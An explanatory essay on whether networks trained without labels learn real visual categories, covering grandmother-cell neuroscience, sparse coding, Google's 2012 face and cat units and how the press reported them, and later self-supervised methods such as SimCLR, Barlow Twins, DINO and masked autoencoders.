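# Visual categories learned without labels, and whether they are categories of the world

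## Background: units, features and learning without labels

An artificial neural network can learn to sort images into kinds without labels that identify those kinds. Researchers have trained networks on large collections of photographs without captions or labels, then found individual parts of the networks that respond strongly to human faces, cats, bodies or scenes. Something in the photographs or the training procedure was enough to produce these parts.

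A network that learns a visual category without labels may have found a division that exists in nature. It may instead have reproduced the way people sort things, since people chose what to photograph. Or it may have picked up dataset statistics, meaning regularities that hold in one collection of images because of how people took, chose or cropped them.

### A photograph of a cat inside a network

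A computer stores a colour photograph of a cat, 200 pixels wide and 200 high, as a list of 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network is a long calculation that turns this list into other lists in a series of steps, called layers. Each number in a layer's list comes from one unit, or artificial neuron, and is called that unit's activation for the photograph.

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit in the first layer takes in the brightness of four neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 for the two on the left and −1 for the two on the right. Where a bright window (0.9) meets the edge of the cat's dark ear (0.2), the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. In the middle of the ear, where all four pixels are at 0.2,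 the sum is 0. The unit has a high activation wherever something bright lies to the left of something dark, whether the boundary belongs to a cat or a door frame.

Units in the second layer take these activations as their inputs. One of them might add the activations for two slanting edges that meet at a point, and so respond to the tip of the ear. Several layers on, a unit might combine ear tips, eyes and whiskers and respond to cats' faces. The arithmetic allows for such units, but only experiments can show whether real networks are organized this neatly.

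A feature is any property of images that a network computes in this way. It may be represented by one unit or by a combination of units, none of which is very informative by itself. The list of activations in a late layer is the photograph's embedding. If the layer has 1,000 units, the embedding is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and we can find which other photographs have embeddings near it.

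The weights usually start out random, and training changes them a little at a time to make one chosen quantity, the training objective, as small or as large as possible.

### With labels and without

In supervised learning, a person has labelled every training image with the correct category. Given a photograph of a cat, the network produces a score for "cat", "dog" and every other category on a list, and the objective penalises a low score for "cat". A unit that responds to cats is not very surprising in such a network, because any unit that helps to identify cats lowers the penalty.

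Unsupervised learning has no such answers. A common form of it is the autoencoder, a network that turns the photograph into an internal code and then rebuilds the photograph from that code. It is trained to minimize the difference between the original and the copy. Self-supervised learning creates a task with right answers from the images. One version takes two crops from the cat photograph, say the head and the paws, and trains the network to give them embeddings that are similar to each other and different from those of other photographs. The answer, that the two crops belong together, comes from the photograph rather than from a category label, so many researchers count this as a form of unsupervised learning.

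### Grandmother cells

The idea that a single unit might stand for a whole category came from brain research. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces its best-known name, the "grandmother cell", to a joke that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT in 1969. In the joke, a fictional Russian surgeon found and removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother. The patient still understood what a mother was, but had lost all associations with his own. The surgeon then moved on to "grandmother cells". At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed that the brain contains "gnostic units" for complex things such as faces. Barwich notes that users of Lettvin's term never settled whether the cell was supposed to stand for one individual (my grandmother) or a class (any grandmother). A cat unit in a network would stand for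 a class.

Recordings soon gave the joke some support, though less than its fame suggests. *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (Desimone, Albright and colleagues, 1984) reports on 151 cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in three anaesthetised monkeys. The team showed the monkeys bars, edges and 14 objects, including a plastic head, a plastic hand, a banana, a snake and some brushes. Of the 110 cells that responded well enough to study, 44 responded about equally to everything. Most of the other 66 only responded more strongly to some stimuli than to others. Two cells responded best to hands and three to faces. The team then searched a small zone deep in a nearby fold of the cortex, where earlier work had reported face cells. There, 17 of 50 cells responded strongly to the plastic head and weakly or not at all to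 anything else.

One hand cell responded to hands in any orientation and over a fourfold range of sizes, but not to a hand-shaped cutout with the gaps between the fingers filled in. Removing the eyes or snout from a face weakened the face cells' responses, and scrambling the parts nearly eliminated them, even though many of the same lines and edges remained. These controls rule out a cell tuned to some local line or patch of colour. Even so, Desimone and colleagues concluded that most cells in the region do not detect particular objects, and that the brain presumably represents an object by a pattern of activity across many cells, with faces, and more rarely hands, as possible exceptions. They also questioned the word "hand", since the cell might have been responding to "four long and one short curved spokes" with the right colour and texture. They kept the word because such a list was already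 close to a description of a hand.

The earlier experimenters had also shown their objects one at a time. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes a later experiment that used whole natural scenes. Face cells in two macaques responded to faces and also to places where a body suggested a face should be, even when something else was there. So how researchers describe a cell depends partly on which pictures they chose to show it.

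The most famous recordings come from people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes recorded 343 single neurons and 650 small groups of neurons. Of these 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to very different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name, which have no obvious visual feature in common.

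Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not call these grandmother cells, partly for a statistical reason. A session lasted about half an hour and used about 90 pictures. If each neuron responded to only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, the pictures would be very unlikely to include it. The researchers found effective pictures fairly easily, so each neuron probably responds to several things. Barwich reports that cells responsive to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The more usual account today is sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons represents each thing and each neuron belongs to more than one group. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, call the one-neuron-per-face theory a straw man. But Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defends the theory,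 arguing that grandmother cells are common in the brain.

Researchers also disagree about whether such neurons track who a person is or only what the person looks like. A recent proposal holds that some of them follow visual resemblance. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) object that the experiment behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted a response at two standard deviations above the resting rate, whereas the 2005 study required five. Quian Quiroga is not a neutral judge of this dispute. Still, eight of the 132 signals that responded in the 2005 study did so to both a person's picture and that person's written name, which visual resemblance does not explain.

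### From edges to faces

None of these recordings shows how a cell comes to respond to faces. Desimone and colleagues speculated that natural selection had favoured special machinery for faces. Alternatively, a brain or a network could learn the response from visual input alone. The first strong evidence for such learning concerned something much simpler than a face.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why neurons at the first stage of visual cortex respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They treated a small patch of an image, I, as a sum of basic patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by an amount aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that minimise

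E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch, summed over its pixels. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once, weighted by λ, and σ is a scaling constant. With S(x) = log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, the penalty before weighting is about 0.69 for using one pattern (amounts 1 and 0) and about 0.81 for spreading the same total energy equally over two (0.71 and 0.71). Minimising E therefore favours a sparse code, in which a few patterns out of a large stock account for any one patch.

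Their data were patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. No term in E specifies edges, but after about 400,000 presentations nearly all of the 192 patterns had become small, localised edges at various angles and scales, much like those the neurons respond to.

The edges came from the photographs, as two comparisons make fairly clear. Principal components analysis, an older method that captures only correlations between pairs of pixels, did not yield localised edges, and it gives much the same patterns for noise with the overall spectrum of a natural image. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from elements they had chosen, their method recovered those elements. They remarked that the edges should not be surprising, since natural images contain such structures. This is a success for learning without labels, but also a warning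 that the method returns whatever its images are made of. Olshausen and Field left open whether the same principles could explain the responses of later visual stages.

Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, got further by stacking layers. They trained each layer in turn to model the activations of the layer below, using the same weights at every position in the image and pressure to keep most units inactive. On natural scenes, the first layer learned edges, but it failed to do so when they removed this pressure. The second layer learned corners and contours. They then trained two further layers on up to 100 unlabelled pictures from a single category, such as faces. The first of these layers learned parts of the object, and the second learned combinations of parts.

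Each feature's specificity was measured by how well it alone distinguished faces from motorbikes and cars, with 1 being a perfect score. In the network trained on faces, the average feature scored 0.39 in the first layer, 0.86 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

Those are high scores, but the network had a good deal of help. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, pointed out that the training pictures were aligned, homogeneous and all from one selected category. Choosing the data this way amounts to a degree of supervision, because a person has already done most of the sorting. The criticism doesn't fully apply to Lee and colleagues, who also trained a network on an unlabelled mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes. Its higher layers still became more specific to one kind of object, but someone had picked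 the four kinds to be very different from one another. Le and colleagues, who had grandmother cells in mind, went on to try a harder test with unsorted frames from YouTube videos. A face unit learned from such frames would suggest that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces together simply because it has seen many of them.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose that someone finds a unit with a high activation for pictures of cats, and announces that the network has discovered cats. That announcement bundles together at least four claims:

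1. The unit responds to the category.
2. The network uses the unit for that category.
3. The category is one that people have.
4. The category exists in the world, independently of people and of the image collection.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

A unit can respond to every cat and still make no difference to the network's output. The layers after it may give it weights close to zero, or other units may carry the same information, so that setting its activation to zero (a "lesion") changes nothing. Recordings alone can show that a unit responds to cats, but not that the network uses it. The monkeys in the 1984 survey, for example, were under anaesthesia and were not performing a recognition task. Lettvin's surgeon ran the right experiment to test whether cells are used when he removed them and checked what the patient had lost.

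A network can also depend on a grouping that nobody has a concept for. In that survey, 28 of the selective cells responded to odd subsets of the objects, such as a brush and a hand, and the experimenters could find no feature or meaning shared by the objects that each cell responded to. If a network had units like these and did worse at its task without them, the first two claims would be true and the third would be false.

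People also have categories that do not exist in the world independently of them. One of the 2005 patients mistook pictures of the Baha'i Temple for pictures of the Sydney Opera House, and the recorded signal rose for both buildings and for the words "Sydney Opera". The signal followed the patient's mistaken grouping. Most human categories are not mistakes, but many exist because of human habits. "Portrait" is a good category, and a network could easily learn it from photographs, yet there would be no portraits without people who pose and frame them. Under the fourth claim, a category must be what philosophers call a natural kind, a grouping that exists whatever people's interests are and that supports reliable inferences from some members to others.

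Whether a network's features match human concepts matters to researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. If the features match, a person can describe the network's workings in ordinary words and may be able to predict what it will do with a new image. A label such as "cat unit" will mislead people when the match is only approximate, especially on images unlike those used to choose the label.

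## The 2012 experiment that found a face unit and a cat unit

In June 2012 Google announced that one of its neural networks had learned to detect cats. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like from YouTube stills, none of them labelled as a cat. The announcement was based on an experiment by Le and colleagues on unsorted video frames, whose main result was a unit that responded to human faces. They looked for a cat unit afterwards, and it was the weakest of the three units they reported.

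### The images and the network

Le and colleagues took one colour frame, 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. To see how common faces were, they ran a standard face detector from the software library OpenCV on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels, and it detected a face in fewer than 3% of them. The faces in the frames varied in position, size and orientation.

The network was an autoencoder with three identical stages of three steps each. In the first step, filtering, each unit took a weighted sum over a small window of its input. In the first stage, this window was 18 by 18 pixels.

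In the second step, pooling, each unit takes a neighbourhood of 5 by 5 filtering units, squares their outputs, adds up the squares and takes the square root. This lets the pooling unit respond to an edge wherever it falls within a small area. Le (2012), in *Tera-scale deep learning*, illustrates this with two filters that detect the same edge in different places. When the edge is in the first place, the filters output 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. When the edge moves to the second, they output 0 and 1, and the pooled value is still 1.

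The last step, local contrast normalisation, subtracts a weighted average of neighbouring activations from each activation, then divides the result by the strength of nearby activity. This makes the activations for a dim photograph of a face similar to those for a bright one.

Many image networks, including the one that Lee and colleagues trained in 2009, use the same weights at every position in the image. Le and colleagues gave each position its own weights. Shared weights build in tolerance to shifts, but separate weights let the network learn tolerance to other changes too. Separate weights also made the network much larger, with about a billion weights when other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Each unit in the top layer belonged to one region of the image and, without shared weights, could learn about faces only from those that appeared there.

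### What the training objective rewards

Each stage of the network contributes a quantity of this form, which training makes as small as possible:

Σᵢ ( ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ).

Here xᵢ is the i-th input to the stage. W₁ contains the filtering weights, and W₂ contains the weights that reconstruct the input from the filters' outputs. Hⱼ specifies which filters pooling unit j combines, and it stays fixed during training. ε is a small constant, and λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much the second term counts.

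The first term is the reconstruction error, as in Olshausen and Field's objective. Minimizing it alone would not produce anything very interesting, since filters that each copied one pixel could make the error zero.

The second term, a sparsity penalty, is also like theirs, except that it counts activity by pool. If two filters each output 1 for the same image, the penalty before weighting is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, when they are in the same pool, and 1 + 1 = 2 when they are in separate pools. (Both figures ignore ε and the overlap between pools.) So training tends to put filters that are active on the same images into the same pool. Filters for slightly shifted versions of one edge are often active together, and pooling them gives a unit that tolerates the shift. The second and third stages do the same with the outputs of the stage below, so a unit near the top can tolerate larger and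 more complicated changes.

Neither term refers to faces, or to any task other than reconstructing the input with few active features. The team trained all three stages together for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

### The search for a face unit

To find out what the network had learned, Le and colleagues put together 37,000 test images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the rest were pictures of other things from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, they found the lowest and highest activation, placed 20 equally spaced thresholds in between, and used each threshold to sort faces from everything else. They scored each unit by its best accuracy across the 20 thresholds and reported the best unit in the network. They tested for cat faces and human bodies in the same way, with the same proportion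 of positive images.

| | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best linear filter | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.7% or 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% or 74.8% |

The paper's text and tables give slightly different figures for bodies and cats. The linear filters here were templates, 100,000 random patches that the team cut from the training images. The team scored each one by how closely the test images resembled it. The best template for faces was presumably a patch that contained a face.

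The best face unit is right 81.7% of the time, but always answering "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time. That rule makes 13,026 errors, one for each face, while the best unit makes about 6,770, or 48% fewer. The face unit also makes about 30% fewer errors than the best template. The cat unit makes only about 28% fewer errors than always answering "no cat".

Le and colleagues call these units detectors, which overstates their accuracy if a detector is a unit that fires for nearly all images of a category and almost nothing else. They do not say how many of the face unit's errors were missed faces and how many were false alarms. Given the total number of errors, the unit must have fired for about a quarter of the other images if it missed only 5% of the faces, or missed more than 40% of the faces if it fired for only 5% of the other images. The unit is selective for faces, meaning that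 its activation tends to be higher for them. Later researchers have better ways to measure this selectivity.

The test faces came from one collection and the other images from another, so a unit could gain some accuracy from differences in framing or style that have nothing to do with faces. The cat test has the same weakness. In the body test, however, both kinds of image came from one set of black-and-white pictures made for pedestrian detection, and the best unit still did clearly better than the best template. Differences between collections are therefore unlikely to account for all three results.

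A large network with plenty of computing power is not enough by itself either. The team trained more conventional autoencoders and a clustering method on the same 1,000 machines for three days, and none produced a face unit with an accuracy above 72.5%. When the team removed contrast normalisation from their own network and retrained it, the accuracy of its best face unit fell to 78.5%.

### Labels chose the unit

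Labels had no influence on the network's weights, but Le and colleagues used them to choose which unit to call the face unit and which of its 20 thresholds to use.

Luck explains very little of the face unit's score. In a search through enough units, some will separate faces from other images by chance. But when the team searched an untrained network in the same way, its best unit scored 67.0%, only 2.2 points above always answering "no". The team chose the unit and threshold on the same images they used to report the score, when ideally they would have used separate sets. With 37,000 images, though, the random error in a score is only about 0.2 of a percentage point, so this can't have inflated the result by much.

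How the researchers found these units matters for the claim that the network discovered a category. The trained network had a great many units, and nothing in it marked any of them as more important than the others. The researchers started with the concept of a face and looked for the unit that fitted it best. They then tried cats and bodies because these are common on YouTube. Such a search always returns a best unit for whatever category is chosen, and it can't find a category that the searcher hasn't thought of. The slides that Le and colleagues prepared for the conference include pictures for 13 other features, identified only by number. We can't tell from the experiment what share of the units match anything that people have a word for.

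The experiment gives good evidence that unlabelled images can produce a unit that responds to a human category, but much weaker evidence that a network trained without labels would divide the world into the same categories as people do. The team also did not lesion the face unit, so they had no evidence that the network used it for anything.

### Training without the faces

Le and colleagues then used the OpenCV program to remove every training image in which it detected a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy on the face test dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best template.

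The most informative control in the paper removed images from the training data but kept the network design, the objective and the search for the best unit the same. Those three things therefore cannot explain the original score on their own, which means the face unit came from the data.

It is less clear that the face unit came from the faces in the data. A frame with a face in it usually also shows hair and shoulders, and often a room, so removing such frames takes these away too and leaves a smaller training set. Training a second network after removing the same number of frames at random would show the effect of the smaller set, but the team did not report doing this or say how many frames they had removed. The smaller set might explain some of the drop, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

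The program will also have missed some faces, particularly small ones and those turned away from the camera, which makes the remaining 72.5% accuracy hard to interpret. The 5.5-point improvement over the untrained network could come from the missed faces, or from features learned from other things that happen to be useful for faces, such as dark spots on a light oval. Later experiments controlled their networks' input much more tightly.

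The test also cannot settle whether the category exists in the world. Removing the faces would make a network do worse whether it had found a real division in nature or had only learned what people tend to record on camera, because it would need to see examples in either case.

One such habit is to put a face in the middle of the picture at a convenient size. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, from the same year, Coates, Karpathy and Ng tested whether this habit could be responsible. They cut 57 million small patches at random positions and scales from 1.4 million YouTube thumbnails. Most of the patches showed clutter or parts of things, and they estimated that far fewer than one in a thousand contained a well-framed face. They used a much simpler method, which groups similar patches and then repeats the process on the results.

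Some of the 150,000 features the researchers learned this way were selective for faces. The researchers scored the features by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if a feature picks out most of the faces with few false alarms. The best feature scored 86%, compared with 77% for a linear classifier trained on labelled faces. They concluded that the selectivity does not come from careful framing, and for faces this seems right. But people had already chosen to point cameras at faces before the images were randomly cropped, which is why faces were the most common object in the thumbnails.

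### Shifted faces and computed faces

A unit that responded to faces of only one size and angle would be little better than a template. To test for this, Le and colleagues shifted and rescaled ten face images, and used ten sequences in which a person's head turns. According to their slides, the shifts went up to 20 pixels, the rotation up to 90 degrees, and the scale from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original size. This fourfold range of scales is the same as for the hand cell that Desimone and colleagues recorded in a monkey. Le and colleagues plotted the unit's average response and judged it robust to all these changes.

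The rotation result is the most interesting because a face in profile shares few pixels with the same face seen from the front, and nobody designed the network to treat them alike. But the result is an average over only ten faces, which could hide a unit that responds strongly to some of them and hardly at all to others. The team also did not rotate or rescale other objects, so the curves don't show how well the unit tells a face in profile from, say, a vase.

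To see what the unit responded to most, the team looked at the 48 test images with the highest activations. They also computed an image from scratch by adjusting its pixels to maximise f(x), the unit's activation for an image x, while holding the norm of x fixed (‖x‖ = 1). The result was a blurry but recognisable face. The same procedure produced a cat's face for the cat unit, and newspapers printed that picture.

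These pictures count against the suspicion that the units were responding to something trivial, like a patch of skin colour. But they have limits, some of which Le and colleagues point out. The images with the highest activations may partly reflect noise, and the computed image may activate the unit more than similar images do without being the best overall. Both methods show only what activates a unit most strongly, so they can't explain why a unit whose ideal image is a face still makes nearly 7,000 errors in 37,000 images.

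### The ImageNet result used labels

The paper has a second main result, which reporters often confused with the first. Le and colleagues took a network already trained on unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images, added a classifier for each ImageNet category on top, and then used supervised learning to train the entire network on labelled ImageNet photographs. On the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, its accuracy was 15.8%, a 70% relative improvement over the previous best of 9.3%.

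The team also trained the same network from random weights, using only the labelled images, and it scored 13.6%. Unsupervised learning therefore added 2.2 points of the 6.5-point gain. The other 4.3 points, which make up most of the reported 70% improvement, did not depend on it. The unlabelled images also helped on an older version of the dataset with about 10,000 categories, where the network scored 16.1% without them and 19.2% with them, against a previous best of 16.7%. Because labelled training adjusted every layer, the result does not show that the face unit or the cat unit contributed anything.

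### The story in the press

The network processed a fixed set of still images, and after training, Google's researchers searched its units for one that responded to cats. Most people know the experiment from a *New York Times* article, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (Markoff, 2012). It described a simulated brain of 16,000 processors that the researchers "turned loose on the Internet" to look for cats. The 16,000 in the headline were processor cores in 1,000 computers.

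Markoff also wrote that the network had roughly doubled the previous accuracy at recognising 20,000 kinds of object. The improvement was 70%, and he didn't mention that this part of the experiment had used labels. Datamation's *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* then combined the two results and wrongly reported that the network had taught itself to recognise cats "and 19,999 other items".

Some discrepancies come from the researchers rather than from journalists. The paper gives the training time as three days, but Dean and Ng wrote of showing the network YouTube video "for a week". Le's slides also give a week, so there may have been more than one run. Smithsonian magazine's *One Step Closer to a Brain* gives ten days. The word "video" is also misleading, because the network saw only one frame from each video and so never saw anything move.

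In Markoff's article, Jeff Dean said that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat", then added, "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats." If that guess was right, the cat unit stood for the front of a cat's face, and nothing in the experiment shows that the network linked it to the units for side views. People who have the concept of a cat know that both views show the same animal. Andrew Ng was more careful in the same article, and called the comparison between the network's weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful".

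### What became of the method

Ng also told Markoff it would be fantastic if current algorithms only had to run on a larger scale, but he suspected the right algorithm was still missing. A follow-up the next year, with Ng among its authors and some help from Le, supports his suspicion. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained a very similar network of 1.8 billion weights on 10 million YouTube thumbnails, using graphics processors in place of most of the machines. Their best units scored 88.2% for faces, 80.2% for upper bodies and 73.0% for cats, while the best unit in an untrained network scored 64.8% on each. The original finding therefore holds up, but when they trained a network of 11 billion weights on the same images, its best units scored lower on all three tests (86.5%, 74.5% and 69.4%).

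By then the field was moving from unlabelled to labelled data. In 2012 AlexNet, a network trained entirely on labelled ImageNet photographs, beat earlier methods in the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Other researchers soon found that features learned from labelled photographs worked well on very different images. *Feature Learning Escapades* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the change at Google, where Karpathy spent two summers as an intern. The team that became Google Brain was excited about enormous autoencoders and unlabelled data in 2011, but by 2013 it was training large supervised networks on everything it could find.

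Karpathy, who had worked on the random-patch experiment, had also come to doubt that learning from unlabelled images could work even in principle. He argued that nothing distinguishes a face from a bush or the corner of a ceiling for an algorithm that has only pixels. He is right that the objective of the 2012 networks gave faces no priority over any other recurring pattern, and that it took labels to pick out the units people cared about. But his claim goes too far, since those networks did develop units that respond to faces.

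Karpathy's essay is also relevant to the suggestion by Le and colleagues that a baby could learn to group faces simply by seeing many of them. He imagines a toddler watching random internet images flash on a monitor for months, and doubts that the child would learn to understand the visual world. Real children see a continuous scene in depth and can act on it, and they start with some circuits already in place. The 2012 network had none of these advantages but still developed a face unit, so some selectivity for faces is possible without them. It remains unclear how much of a child's ability also comes simply from seeing many faces.

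Some groups continued to build larger versions. *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (Ni, Pearce and colleagues, 2015) reported work in progress on an unsupervised network with 15 billion weights. Years later, in *Unsupervised Learning Ascendent*, Ng wrote that these early ideas had "contributed only marginally to practical performance back then", and welcomed their return as self-supervised learning.

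## What learning without labels does and does not leave out

A network learns without labels when nobody has annotated its training images with categories, captions or anything else, and its objective depends only on the images. The 2012 network and its more successful successors fit this definition. But the definition excludes only one kind of human guidance. People still choose the photographs and the augmentations, which are artificial changes, such as cropping or recolouring, that the network learns to ignore. They also design the objective and the network, and usually adjust both until the result does well on a labelled test.

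Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that "unlabelled" does not mean "without human supervision". When an object sits in the middle of a photograph, a photographer chose to frame it that way and someone building a dataset chose to keep the picture. A method can also get some guidance indirectly from a network already trained elsewhere, since it can inherit whatever that network learned. Lao reviewed 287 papers from a leading computer vision conference with "unsupervised" in their titles, and found that a growing share relied on such a network from 2020 to 2025.

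Supervised learning takes far more information from people than unsupervised learning does. Lao considers the reply that the distinction is mostly verbal because every learning system depends on human choices, but that goes too far. Labels for 1,000 categories supply about 10 bits of information for each of a million photographs and directly identify which photographs belong together, whereas a list of augmentations fits on one page and contains no category names. Whether so short a list can account for the categories that networks learn depends on how the objectives use it.

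### Matching two views of one photograph

Contrastive learning trains a model to match a crop of a photograph with another crop of the same photograph, chosen from a set that also includes crops of other photographs. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) named the objective InfoNCE. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) applied a version of it to images in SimCLR, the system described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

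SimCLR takes a batch of N photographs and makes two views of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. The network turns each view into an embedding z. For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ].

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum is over the other 2N − 1 views, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes high similarities from low ones.

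An example batch has one cat photograph and one car photograph, with τ = 0.5. If a cat view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with each car view, the fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22 + 1.22) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If it is equally similar to all three, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Training lowers the loss, so it brings the two cat views together and moves the car views away from them.

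Chen and colleagues' largest batches had 8,192 photographs, which gave each view one right answer and 16,382 wrong ones. For a photograph of a cat, a batch of that size from a varied collection will usually contain other cats, and the loss treats them as wrong answers, just like the cars. No term in the loss rewards similar embeddings for two different cats, and one term penalizes them.

The embeddings still carried a good deal of information about categories. After training a network on ImageNet without labels, Chen and colleagues froze it and used the labels to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. The probe put 76.5% of photographs into the right one of 1,000 categories. This matched a standard network trained with labels, but Chen and colleagues' network was much larger. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network of the standard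 size scores 69.3% when trained by their method and 76.5% when trained with labels. Because the probe learns from labels, its score shows only that the categories are easy to read out of the embeddings.

### Matching without wrong answers

The wrong answers in contrastive learning prevent collapse, in which the network gives every image the same embedding. Any two views then match perfectly, and the embedding is useless. Zbontar and colleagues found a way to prevent this without comparing different photographs. Their objective is

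Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²,

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between unit i's activation for the first view of each photograph and unit j's activation for the second. The first term is small when each unit responds to both views alike. If a unit responds to fur in one crop of the cat, it should respond to the other crop too. The second term is small when different units carry different information, so a thousand copies of the fur unit would incur a large penalty.

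With both terms, a linear probe scored 71.4% after a shortened training run, compared with 57.3% without the second term and 0.1% without the first, the score expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. Almost everything the network learned about categories therefore depended on the first term, which rewards agreement between views. Neither term pushes the representations of two particular cat photographs apart, so a network can learn categories without contrasting each photograph with others.

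*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, a method that uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Each takes a crop of a photograph and produces a probability distribution over many outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher receives only large crops, typically covering more than half the photograph, while the student also receives small ones. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise −Σ Pₜ log Pₛ, where Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. For example, the student must learn to predict from a crop of a cat's paw what the teacher will output for a crop showing most of the cat.

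The teacher has no outside knowledge, because its weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Two adjustments prevent collapse: subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs stops the same output from being the largest for every image, and sharpening the teacher's probabilities stops them from becoming equal. When Caron and colleagues used an exact copy of the student as the teacher, training failed and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

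The most telling result in "Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" came from a test that required no trained classifier. Each test photograph was assigned a category by a vote among the labelled photographs with the nearest embeddings, usually the nearest 20. A small DINO network got 78.3% right on ImageNet this way. This is better evidence than a linear probe that photographs of one category lie close together, because the labels only name groups of neighbours that already exist.

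### Predicting what is hidden

Masked prediction does not use pairs of views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into patches, hid about 75% of them at random, and trained a network to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. If only a few patches were missing, the network could presumably fill each gap by continuing the surrounding colours and edges. When three quarters are missing, it helps to have learned that a visible ear and paw usually have a furry body between them.

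Their largest masked autoencoder reached 87.8% on ImageNet, but only after further training with labels adjusted all its weights. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) lists 78.0% for a linear probe on a masked autoencoder of that size. Rebuilding pixels requires a lot of detail that is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cat, which may be why the categories are harder to read out.

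Later systems combine the objectives. DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 6.7 billion weights and starts training with the sum of three terms. The first is DINO's matching of whole views. The second, iBOT, hides patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's embeddings of those patches rather than their pixels. The third, with a weight of 0.1, spreads the embeddings of a batch evenly through the space.

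### An outline is not a category

DINO became well known for pictures in which the network seems to trace the objects in a photograph. They come from the design of the vision transformer, a network that gives each patch of an image its own embedding and updates it, layer by layer, with information from the other patches. An extra embedding, the class token, gathers information from the whole image. (The name comes from supervised networks. In DINO no class is attached to it.)

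In the last layer, the class token has a list of numbers called a query, q, and each patch has a list called a key, k. As *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) explains, the product q·k measures how much the class token draws on that patch. Colouring each patch by this value gives an attention map, and keeping only the highest values gives an outline. The layer computes these products in several parallel heads, and different heads often pick out different objects or parts.

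Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and compared them with outlines drawn by people. They measured overlap as the area inside both the patches and the outlines, divided by the area inside either.

| Network | Overlap with human outlines |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 22.0% |
| Trained with labels | 27.3% |
| DINO | 45.9% |

For two regions of equal size, 45.9% means each covers about 63% of the other. These outlines are rough, but the same design trained with labels produces outlines barely better than those from random weights.

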